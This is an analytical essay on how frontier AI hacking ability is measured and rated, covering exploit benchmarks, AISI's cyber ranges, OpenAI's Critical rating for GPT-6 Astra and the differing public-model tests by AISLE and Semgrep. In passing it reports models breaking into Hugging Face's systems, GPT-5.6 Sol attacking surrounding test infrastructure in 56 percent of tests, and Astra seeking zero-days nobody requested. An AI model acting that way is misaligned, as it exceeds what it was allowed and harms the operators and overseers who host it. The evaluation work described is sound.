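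In ExploitGym, the secret value proves that an attack worked, and two AI judges decide only which flaw it used. Lee and Brumley object to using AI models as judges of success, so their objection doesn't apply here. On 58 cases labelled by human experts, one judge agreed with the experts on all 58 and the other on 56.

The highest achievable score on ExploitGym is unknown, because Wang and colleagues do not have a working exploit for every flaw and some may be impossible to exploit. A score of 157 out of 898 (17 percent) may therefore be a better performance than it appears. The time limit also affects scores. Given six hours instead of two, Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks towards the end, whereas Opus 4.6 had stopped making progress after half an hour. A failure does not always mean that a task was too hard. Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than its predecessor partly because it often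 decided early that a flaw was unusable, and GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds.

A model that is given the flaw is roughly like an attacker with an N-day, a flaw that is public but not yet patched everywhere. An attacker who wants a zero-day must first find one, and the whole search can cost far more than the run that succeeds. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, for just under $20,000. One run, which cost less than $50, found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

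Known flaws are also a problem because a model may have read about them in training. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench. The security company MindFort says that test consisted of 20 high-severity V8 flaws, so the score is not directly comparable with Mythos Preview's 18 out of 41. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 39.0 percent on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, and 42.4 percent on ExploitGym.

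The drop from 100 to 39 percent may mean that Astra had learned about the older flaws, or that the newer ones are harder to exploit. Both probably contributed, but the scores alone don't show how much each did. Anthropic had already turned to zero-days to judge Mythos Preview, partly because a model can't have learned about flaws that nobody had found.

### Real systems and unreliable labels

Searches for zero-days are hard to compare as tests because each involves different software, tools and luck. The security testing company Irregular tries to make them comparable. Its *FrontierCyber* describes a set of challenges on real phones, routers, databases and other systems, most with their normal defences. The company plants no flaws and suggests no route. In each challenge, every model starts from the same position with the same goal, such as reading a protected file, and proves success by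 recovering a hidden value.

Irregular also looks for partial progress. On one phone, it installed an app with a distinctive name that a web browser has no legitimate way to access. If that name appears in the model's reasoning during an attack through the browser, the model has probably got past a barrier, even if it never reaches its goal.

Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, compares the model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on 226 challenges. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34.

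| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol's results rose slightly from Easy to Hard. If the difficulty labels are accurate, success should instead fall from each level to the next. Irregular doesn't explain why these results differ from that pattern.

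Chance may explain part of the nine-point gap between Astra's Medium and Hard scores. If there were 70 challenges at each level, the difference would have a standard error of about eight percentage points, so a gap that size would be unremarkable. The difficulty labels are also predictions, because the challenges have no planted flaw and nobody knows in advance how hard they are. Irregular estimates difficulty from features such as the programming language, how much scrutiny the code has had and how many steps an attack is likely to need. It warns that any single estimate can be wrong, and it later checks the estimates against how models performed.

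A deeper problem is that people and models may find different things hard. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* describes a scoring system meant to rate a challenge's difficulty the same whether a human or an AI attempts it. But a model can read a large body of unfamiliar code much faster than a person, and may then fail at something an expert finds routine. A difficulty label based on human experience would not reflect these differences. A result such as "solves 39 percent of Hard challenges" is therefore weak evidence of how skilled a human attacker the model could replace.

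The total is more reliable, because both models attempted the same challenges and any mislabelling affected them equally. Irregular advises against comparing a June run of one model with a September run of another, even on the same version of the benchmark, because flaws become public and vendors patch their products in the meantime.

The empty Elite row is also weaker evidence of a limit than it looks, because at most about 30 of the 226 challenges can be Elite, assuming the percentages are shares of challenges solved. Sol solved 34 challenges but no more than about 17 percent at any level, so the three lower levels must contain nearly 200.

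Some of Astra's individual discoveries are better evidence of severity than the percentages. In the most alarming case, it found and exploited a zero-day, or previously unknown flaw, in what was then the latest release of a widely used database system. Anyone who could connect to a vulnerable server could use the flaw to run commands on it and read its data. Astra also found a zero-day in a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had disabled the browser's sandbox, which an attacker would need a second flaw to escape. A third zero-day, on an up-to-date phone, let an app with permission to read text messages change or delete them.

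### A whole network

None of this shows whether a model can carry out a complete intrusion, where each step depends on the one before. AISI tests this in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. The best known is The Last Ones, a corporate network of about 20 machines. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack takes 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A model that doesn't finish still gets credit for the milestones it reached.

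In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version completed it in six of ten attempts, and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. AISI noted that its estimate of what the best models could do had changed although no new model had come out.

The Last Ones is an easy target because AISI built weaknesses into the network for models to find, nobody defends it, and the attacker starts with a foothold inside. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios in July that tests were still "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026). Slater's company sells AI agents that simulate attacks, but his criticism applies to a range like this one.

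AISI's harder range, Zero Energy, removes one of these advantages because it has no planted route. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the range as a test of whether models can find their own way through a company network that specialists have designed and reviewed for security. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it over five months, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The fictional company does sensitive commercial research and keeps its corporate, management and research systems separate. The model starts without a login, and AISI gives it only an objective, which is to gain administrator control over the research systems.

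AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) give the details.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
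| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The five-hour run in Constantin's headline, which cost about $50, was much faster than the typical run. Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of reliability, though a model that succeeds only 78 percent of the time would still get twelve in a row about 5 percent of the time. GPT-6 Astra's figure leaves out runs that did not finish, so it would overstate the model's reliability if the model was doing poorly in those runs.

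The models formed theories about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test those theories, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range to withstand the models for much longer.

Several features of the test made the models' task easier than a real attack would be:

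- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the results do not reflect what models do when safeguards are engaged, as they are for the public.
- Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security team watched the network, and no person or AI responded to the intrusion.
- A mistake in setting up the network's router gave the models more access than AISI intended. They could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, which should have been the first stage of the attack.
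- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that helps protect stored credentials, because it did not work well on simulated machines. The software also lacked any patches issued since September.
- The goal was narrow. Recovering one administrator's password data was enough, and the models did not have to steal research or stay hidden.

The absence of defenders is probably the most important of these. A median run lasted more than 15 hours, and an alert security team might notice an intruder in that time. Irregular also tested evasion, where GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51. If that result carries over, the newer models became much better at breaking into networks without becoming much better at avoiding detection.

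Because of the router mistake, Zero Energy is a poor test of whether a model can get into a well-protected network from outside. The mistake does not explain the difference between the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same range.

Other features may have made the test harder than real life. The network was small and new, with none of the forgotten accounts and outdated software that accumulate in a working organisation. Zorz reported that better tools, larger budgets or a human guide could also improve on these results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Everything in Zero Energy ran on the fictional company's own machines, so it is unclear how well the results transfer to the many companies that use cloud services to manage logins.

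### Measuring ability in hours

AISI also tries to summarise progress in a single number, the cyber time horizon. This is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

The estimate comes from a set of self-contained exercises that each test a particular skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of these tasks and had experts estimate the rest. It then runs each model on all of them and works out from the success rates how long a task can be before the model's reliability falls to 80 percent. Finally, it fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models over time:

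$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$$

Here $H_0$ is the horizon at the start, $t$ is the number of months since then, and $d$ is the doubling time. In November 2025 AISI put the doubling time at 8 months, which means the horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which means 5.9-fold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend or a one-off jump.

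Other groups have found similar rates. The research organisation METR had earlier measured time horizons for software engineering, and AISI calculates that those results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a separate study of hacking skills by Lyptus Research. That study, conducted with ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

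These numbers depend on which models go into the curve. In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the software horizon doubled about every six months across models from 2023 and 2024, but about every three months when only the 2024 models were used. AISI checked its own estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This is reassuring about the trend up to February, but leaving out models cannot correct for problems with the tasks.

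One such problem is the limit on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allows 2.5 million per task to keep results comparable over time, and it acknowledges that this understates what models can do. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in its median run, about 29 times the limit. The limit probably also makes progress look slower than it is, because recent models benefit most from extra tokens.

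AISI cannot simply remove the limit, because it has too few hard tasks. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and it solved the sixth whenever AISI lifted the limit. If a model never fails, AISI cannot find the task length at which its reliability drops to 80 percent, so its horizon could be 15 hours or 150. AISI also has few human timings for these long tasks, so their lengths are uncertain.

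A time horizon is therefore reasonable evidence that models were improving quickly up to early 2026, but poor evidence of how capable the best ones are now. It also doesn't measure how long an attack a model can carry out. A 12-hour exercise has one clear problem and no one defending, whereas an expert's 12 hours on a real network would include many false starts and decisions about what to try next.

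### Matching the test to the claim

Claims about severity need the right kind of test, because a high score on one test may leave the most important part of a claim untested.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ladder | The model can find an unknown flaw and take over a program | Whether it can do so in a program the attacker chooses |
| Firefox 147, ExploitBench, ExploitGym | The model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit | Whether it could have found the flaw, and sometimes whether it remembered the answer |
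| FrontierCyber | The model can break into current products | How rare that skill is, since the difficulty labels are unreliable |
| The Last Ones, Zero Energy | The model can carry an attack through many stages alone | Whether it would succeed against people who fight back |
| Time horizons | How fast ability is growing on similar tasks | How far the strongest models can go |

A wider scope does not always mean greater severity. Zero Energy is by far the largest of these tests, but its result concerns one small, fictional company. A single exploit for an up-to-date database used by thousands of real organisations could do much more damage, even if the model that wrote it could not get past the first machine on AISI's range.

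## Turning test results into a risk level

Several developers have published frameworks that define levels of dangerous capability in advance and state what the company must do at each level, because a test score, such as 86 of 226 challenges solved, does not settle whether the company may release a model. OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. In 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, and later GPT-6.2 Astra. Whether the models deserved that rating depends on both the test results and the wording of the threshold.

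### How scores become a rating

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If someone stole every record from the few hundred clinics that use the booking program, the patients would suffer badly, but the damage would fall far below that threshold.

Under the framework, OpenAI first runs automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached a given risk level. The company can then order "deep dives", such as attacks supervised by experts or tests by outside organisations. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

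The biology results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) show how the thresholds work. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, Astra scored 56 percent. The threshold was 31 percent, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scores. Astra passed three of the four tests for the High level, with refusals counted as correct to avoid understating its ability. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as High.

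The card gives no comparable pass marks for cybersecurity. OpenAI describes the results and then says it believes Astra meets the Critical threshold. This kind of judgement can account for problems that a fixed cut-off would miss, such as a model that has memorised the answers. But outsiders can't recalculate the rating or tell which result would have changed it.

### What each level requires

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that currently limit the scale of attacks. It might do so by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High.

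A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that, with tools but no human intervention, it can build working exploits for zero-days "of all severity levels", and can do so against many critical systems that are hardened and in real use. The second is that it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal. Critical is therefore for a new kind of threat, whereas High covers an increase in the kinds of attacks that already happen.

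Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the cyber level if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. A model could qualify just by making human hackers much faster. The previous version, from February 2025, required a model to cut the cost of such attacks by a factor of ten or more.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal threshold for cyber capabilities in 2025. It listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate, defined as the ability to greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks.

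| | Novelty | Autonomy | Targets | Scale or harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Not required | Automation is the main example | Reasonably hardened, or any with flaws that matter in practice | Removes a limit on the scale of attacks |
| OpenAI, Critical | Zero-days or new strategies | Full | Hardened | Many critical systems (first route only) |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Not required | Not required | Not specified | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |
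| Anthropic, 2025 (no formal threshold) | Zero-day attacks given as an example | Enhancing human attacks is enough | Not specified | Sophisticated, destructive attacks |

The same model could reach one company's level and miss another's. A tool that let a thousand petty criminals each run ten times as many ordinary attacks might meet Google's definition, and probably OpenAI's High level, but it would fall far short of OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI's wording is easier to test, because a laboratory can check whether a model has built a zero-day exploit. Google's is closer to what people ultimately care about, but applying it requires estimating what attackers would do with the model.

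OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document written with frontier safety laws in mind, refers to harm more directly. Its definition of systemic risk includes any foreseeable and material risk of severe harm from developing, storing, using or deploying OpenAI's most advanced models. A "Critical" capability and a high "systemic risk" are therefore different findings.

### The case for rating Astra Critical

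On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra*, OpenAI believed that Astra had reached that level.

Its most relevant evidence came from tests in which its own experts set Astra to work on a browser and an operating system. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to contribute ideas or steer the research. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model working on parts of the task).

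After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the official release's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and within 12 hours had an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

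Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench adds much less, because the first route to Critical requires zero-days and the benchmark uses known flaws. Astra had also memorised some of the material. OpenAI describes one task in which the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one, and used that instead. The perfect score was on the full set of 41 flaws. The 20 that MindFort described were OpenAI's newer set, built from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. While working on the newer set, Astra found and used two zero-days that nobody had asked it to look for.

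Another internal test, Sandbox Bench, has 22 challenges based on software similar to what OpenAI uses in its systems. All but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra solved ten challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. OpenAI notes that its security does not depend on these programs alone, so the result does not mean that Astra could have broken out of the company's systems.

The outside evidence is more mixed. Astra exploited zero-days in real products, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra and Sol both scored zero on the Elite level, which contained only seven challenges. A model that could solve a third of such challenges would still fail all seven about 6 percent of the time.

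OpenAI and Irregular may disagree less than it appears. They tested different products, there is no agreed definition of "hardened", and Astra may have had more time and computing power in OpenAI's tests. But when OpenAI rated Astra, the only published successes against targets described as hardened came from OpenAI itself.

| Part of the threshold | Evidence | Direct or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
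| Working zero-day exploits | Browser and operating system; Irregular's database and phone | Direct |
| No human intervention | Experts gave no technical guidance, but asked Astra to adapt the browser attack | Mostly direct |
| Hardened, real-world targets | Official browser release and hardened operating system | Direct in OpenAI's tests; Irregular saw no success on fully hardened targets |
| "All severity levels" | Several very serious exploits, but no published breakdown by severity | Partly inferred |
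| "Many" critical systems | Successes against a limited number of products | Inferred |
| New end-to-end strategy from a broad goal | Irregular's multi-stage scenarios and, later, Zero Energy | Inferred, because these were simulations and neither set a standard for novelty |

OpenAI's plainer summary of the threshold is slightly easier to meet than the formal wording. The summary requires only that no person guide each step and that the systems be well protected, while the formal wording allows no human intervention and refers to critical systems. The evidence fits the summary better.

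### What the UK result adds

AISI published its Zero Energy results three months after OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, and two weeks after the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had also rated Critical. Constantin reported that AISI thought the results supported OpenAI's view of both models.

This support matters because it comes from a government body and mainly concerns the second route, the pursuit of a broad goal, for which OpenAI had the least evidence of its own. Results from Irregular's multi-stage scenarios provide similar support. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once and had an average success rate of 59 percent, compared with 27 percent for Sol.

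The result supports the claim but does not prove it. Zero Energy had no defenders, and a router mistake made it easier to attack. Methods that were new to AISI's ranges may not be new to human attackers. The result covers only one network, so it cannot show that either model could exploit many different critical systems.

The Critical rating is nevertheless reasonable for both models. Proving "many" directly would require attacking a large number of hospitals, banks and power companies, or exact copies of their systems. Astra succeeded against two difficult and very different targets, and those are unlikely to be the only two it could break. The zero-day ability has been demonstrated, but its breadth is inferred.

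### What a Critical rating changes

Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical rating is a reason to add safeguards rather than to withhold the model. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. The 2025 text requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but doesn't set out that standard.

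According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The breach at Hugging Face was one reason for the pause. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, until 28 August, and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It released Astra on 3 September after concluding that the safeguards reduced the risk enough.

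Some of the new duties began before the rating was final. Once OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, it required monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with tools. If it had waited for a final rating, the model would have run for weeks without this monitoring. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

The timing was less satisfactory, because OpenAI had expected in 2025 to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was still in progress, and two weeks later OpenAI rated Astra using the old definition. Keeping that definition at least meant that OpenAI did not move the threshold just as a model reached it, but outsiders had no published Critical standard for judging the safeguards.

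### When a rival has released a comparable model

OpenAI's framework allows for the possibility that another developer will release a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then reduce its own, provided that it has rigorously confirmed what the rival has done and that three further conditions hold:

- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
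- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to back up that claim.

The clause changes the safeguards but not the capability rating, so Astra would still be Critical if ten other companies released similar models. The framework also uses a fixed baseline to determine which kinds of capability to track. The test is whether someone could cause the same harm without frontier AI, using tools such as those available in 2021, so a rival's release doesn't affect the result.

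Anthropic's 2025 policy contained a similar exception. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections, but it would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and make the case to the US government for regulation.

The argument for judging risk relative to what is already available is that safeguards also block legitimate work, much of it by defenders. In OpenAI's tests with ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4 percent of tasks that involved building a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is serious. With Daybreak Blue access, it completed 92 percent. If criminals could get the same help from a model without safeguards, restricting ordinary users would mostly hurt people trying to fix their own software.

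The argument for judging risk in absolute terms is that the total risk can be large even when each release adds little to it. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, any one of which would be enough for a serious attack. Each can truthfully claim that its release adds almost no risk, given the other two. If all three reason this way, no company considers itself responsible for the resulting danger.

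The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than its rival is meant to prevent such a race to the bottom. It would barely limit OpenAI if the rival were an open-weight model, because almost any protection is stronger than safeguards that users can remove. OpenAI would then be limited mainly by the condition on overall risk, which is also the hardest to check.

A relative standard also makes sense only for misuse. OpenAI's safeguards for Astra are meant to address both malicious users and harmful actions the model takes without authorisation. A rival's release may give malicious users an alternative, but it doesn't make Astra safer inside OpenAI's own network. It is better to rate capability in absolute terms and consider alternatives only when deciding which safeguards against misuse are worthwhile. OpenAI's framework nearly does this, but its exception is not expressly limited to misuse.

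### From capability to an attacker's costs

Even a correct capability rating may be a poor estimate of risk. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, a 2025 position paper by Kamilė Lukošiūtė and Adam Swanda, argues that an assessment must also consider whether attackers would adopt a model and how much damage it would let them do. Lukošiūtė and Swanda examined models as assistants for hackers, found that the models usually complied with requests but were only moderately accurate, and judged the risk to be moderate.

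Their findings about accuracy are out of date, but the argument still applies, because a model can be extremely good at something that attackers don't need. Suppose a gang can already get into the clinics' booking program by tricking a receptionist into giving up a password. A model that finds a zero-day in the program helps the gang very little, while one that writes convincing messages to a thousand receptionists may help it a great deal.

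Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed an alternative the same year, in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and identified seven typical sequences of attack steps. They then looked for the steps that required the most time, money or skill, and designed tests to measure whether AI reduced those requirements. They also noted that existing tests often neglected how attackers hide and keep their access to a network.

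Irregular estimated that each successful solution cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same price per token, but Astra's evasion score was hardly different from Sol's. Under this approach, Astra is a major change if the cost of finding flaws is what holds attackers back, but it matters less if they are more worried about getting caught.

OpenAI has adopted part of this reasoning. Its threat model for Astra covers three catastrophes: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions. For each, OpenAI asks whether the model reduces the expertise, time, money or effort an attacker needs. The public card includes the benchmark scores but not OpenAI's answers, which are the estimates that would connect the scores to harm.

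A cost-based assessment has weaknesses of its own. Past attacks show what was expensive for past attackers, but a capable model might make a different kind of attack worthwhile. Costs also vary between attackers, since a state agency and a teenager face different bottlenecks. Capability tests are therefore still necessary, particularly for threats without precedent.

### What real attacks add

Reports of actual misuse can show what has become easier for attackers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. According to CyberScoop's article *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, the agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. It thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

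That pattern is much closer to OpenAI's High level, where AI increases the volume of familiar attacks, than to Critical. The Critical rating could still be right, because the strongest models have safeguards, attackers may not yet have learned to use those models well, and investigators are most likely to miss attacks that are truly new. But the pattern suggests that a hospital deciding what to do this month should worry more about unpatched software and weak passwords than about zero-days.

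The incident at Hugging Face, in which models broke into a real company's systems, shows that a model can cause serious harm without having the highest rating, Critical. Astra, the first model that OpenAI designated Critical, was not involved. OpenAI later built a test to see whether models would attack surrounding infrastructure when they were supposed to be solving a difficult exploitation task. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did try to attack that infrastructure in 56 percent of tests, while the more capable Astra never did.

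## Comparing a restricted model with a public one on equal terms

In April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, two security companies tested public models on flaws that Anthropic had showcased. AISLE tested small, cheap models and reported that they recovered much of the same analysis. Semgrep tested much stronger public models on two of the same flaws and reported that none of them found either flaw. The results differ mostly because the companies gave the models different material and used different criteria for what counted as a find.

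### What has to match

Suppose a consultant wants to know whether a cheap public model could have found the mistake in the clinics' booking program. The consultant pastes in the twenty lines that decide who may open a record, mentions that the record number comes from the user's browser, and asks whether anything is wrong. The model finds the mistake, but its task was much easier than a restricted model's would be if that model found the same mistake by reading the whole program, without being told there was one.

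Several conditions have to match before the two results are comparable:

| Condition | An example of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Material | One model gets a single function (a short, self-contained piece of code), the other a project with thousands of files |
| Hints | One prompt mentions the kind of mistake to look for |
| Scaffold | One model can run the program and test its guesses, the other can only answer a question |
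| Token budget | One model has to stop after 2.5 million tokens, the other after 100 million |
| Attempts | One score is for a single attempt, the other for the best of twelve |
| Version and safeguards | One model refuses the task, and the tester records a failure |
| False positives | One model also reports flaws in safe code, and nobody counts them |

The number of attempts matters more than people tend to expect. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

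$$P_k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model that succeeds 10 percent of the time on a single attempt will succeed at least once in twelve attempts 72 percent of the time. The benchmarks that Epoch AI collected include both kinds of scoring. AISI reports the average success rate of single attempts on its hacking exercises, while OpenAI gives credit on its version of a similar test if any of twelve attempts succeeds.

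Which budget to hold equal depends on the question. Giving both models the same number of tokens makes sense for comparing their skill. For estimating what a criminal with $10,000 could do, it is better to give both the same amount of money, so the cheaper model should get more attempts.

### AISLE: one function and a few hints

AISLE's main example was a 17-year-old flaw in the network file-sharing code of FreeBSD, a free operating system. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had, without help, written an exploit for the flaw that gives someone with no account full control of the server.

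*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's founder and chief scientist Stanislav Fort, describes the company's test of eight models. Fort gave each model the function that contained the flaw and explained that it handled data from the network. Each model got one request to assess the code, without tools or any way to run code. All eight found the memory error and rated its severity high or critical. The cheapest model cost 11 cents per million tokens.

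The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder because it depends on a number growing too large for the space that holds it. GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, explained the whole chain of mistakes and suggested essentially the same fix that OpenBSD had adopted. AISLE gave it an A+. Kimi K2 got an A−, and the other six models got grades from B+ down to F. Qwen3 32B, which got the F, had rated the FreeBSD flaw correctly but declared the OpenBSD code safe. Fort calls this uneven frontier "jagged", meaning that no model is best at everything.

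Fort acknowledges that the prompts often contained hints, such as "consider wraparound behavior". Wraparound happens when a number passes its maximum and starts again, so for the OpenBSD flaw this hint nearly gives away the answer.

### What happened when the code was safe

After AISLE published its results, a reader, Chase Brower, gave the repaired FreeBSD function to one of the small models, which still reported a vulnerability. AISLE then ran the old and repaired versions through seven models, usually three times each.

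| Model | Found the flaw in the old code | Recognised the repaired code as safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 |

The models found the flaw in all 20 runs on the old code, but they also reported a flaw in 13 of the 19 runs on the repaired code. For most of them, "vulnerable" was therefore almost a default answer, and the eight-out-of-eight result is weaker evidence of their skill than it seems. GPT-OSS-120b is the exception. Fort published these results in an update to the original article and accepted that a tool with this many false positives would overwhelm maintainers.

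A false-positive rate does far more damage in a large search than in a test on one function. If a share $b$ of all functions contain a flaw, and the model flags a share $s$ of the flawed ones and a share $f$ of the safe ones, then the proportion of its reports that are real is

$$\frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Suppose one function in a thousand has a flaw and the model catches every flaw. If it flags safe code as often as the models did here (13 times in 19), only about one report in 685 is real. Repaired code that closely resembles the flawed original is unusually hard to judge, so the rate on ordinary code is probably lower. But even if the model flags only 1 percent of safe functions, ten of every eleven reports are false.

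AISLE had run another false-positive test, mostly in May 2025, on more than 25 models. It used a short piece of code that looks vulnerable but isn't, because it discards the user's input before using it. Some small models passed while much larger ones failed. The result supports Fort's point about jaggedness, but it is little evidence about Mythos Preview, which was not among the models tested. Two newer public Claude models now pass the test.

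### Semgrep: the whole file

In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep tested five public models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus. It gave each model the whole file containing the FreeBSD or OpenBSD flaw and asked it to find the vulnerability, running the test eight times for each model and flaw. It then repeated the test with only the relevant function. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated? Yes and no*, says the models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and could use various tools, unlike AISLE's models.

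Semgrep gave full credit only if the model's main finding identified the right function and the explanation covered every important part of the flaw. No model earned full credit on a whole file. The table below uses a looser standard, counting runs in which the main finding was in the right function and the model explained part of the flaw. Some of the FreeBSD function runs are counted without that partial explanation.

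| Model | OpenBSD, file | OpenBSD, function | FreeBSD, file | FreeBSD, function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.6-plus | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

DeepSeek R1's results are the least certain. In one OpenBSD run, it described the flaw correctly but then concluded that the code was safe. For the FreeBSD function, Semgrep's summary lists five misses and three empty responses, but its run-by-run table gives the model some credit in four runs.

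Showing the same models a single function instead of a file raised the total from 3 runs in 80 to as many as 67 in 80, with the same flaws. Some of that increase is automatic, since a model that sees only one function can hardly pick the wrong one. But the models did recognise something real, because most of these runs also explained part of what was wrong.

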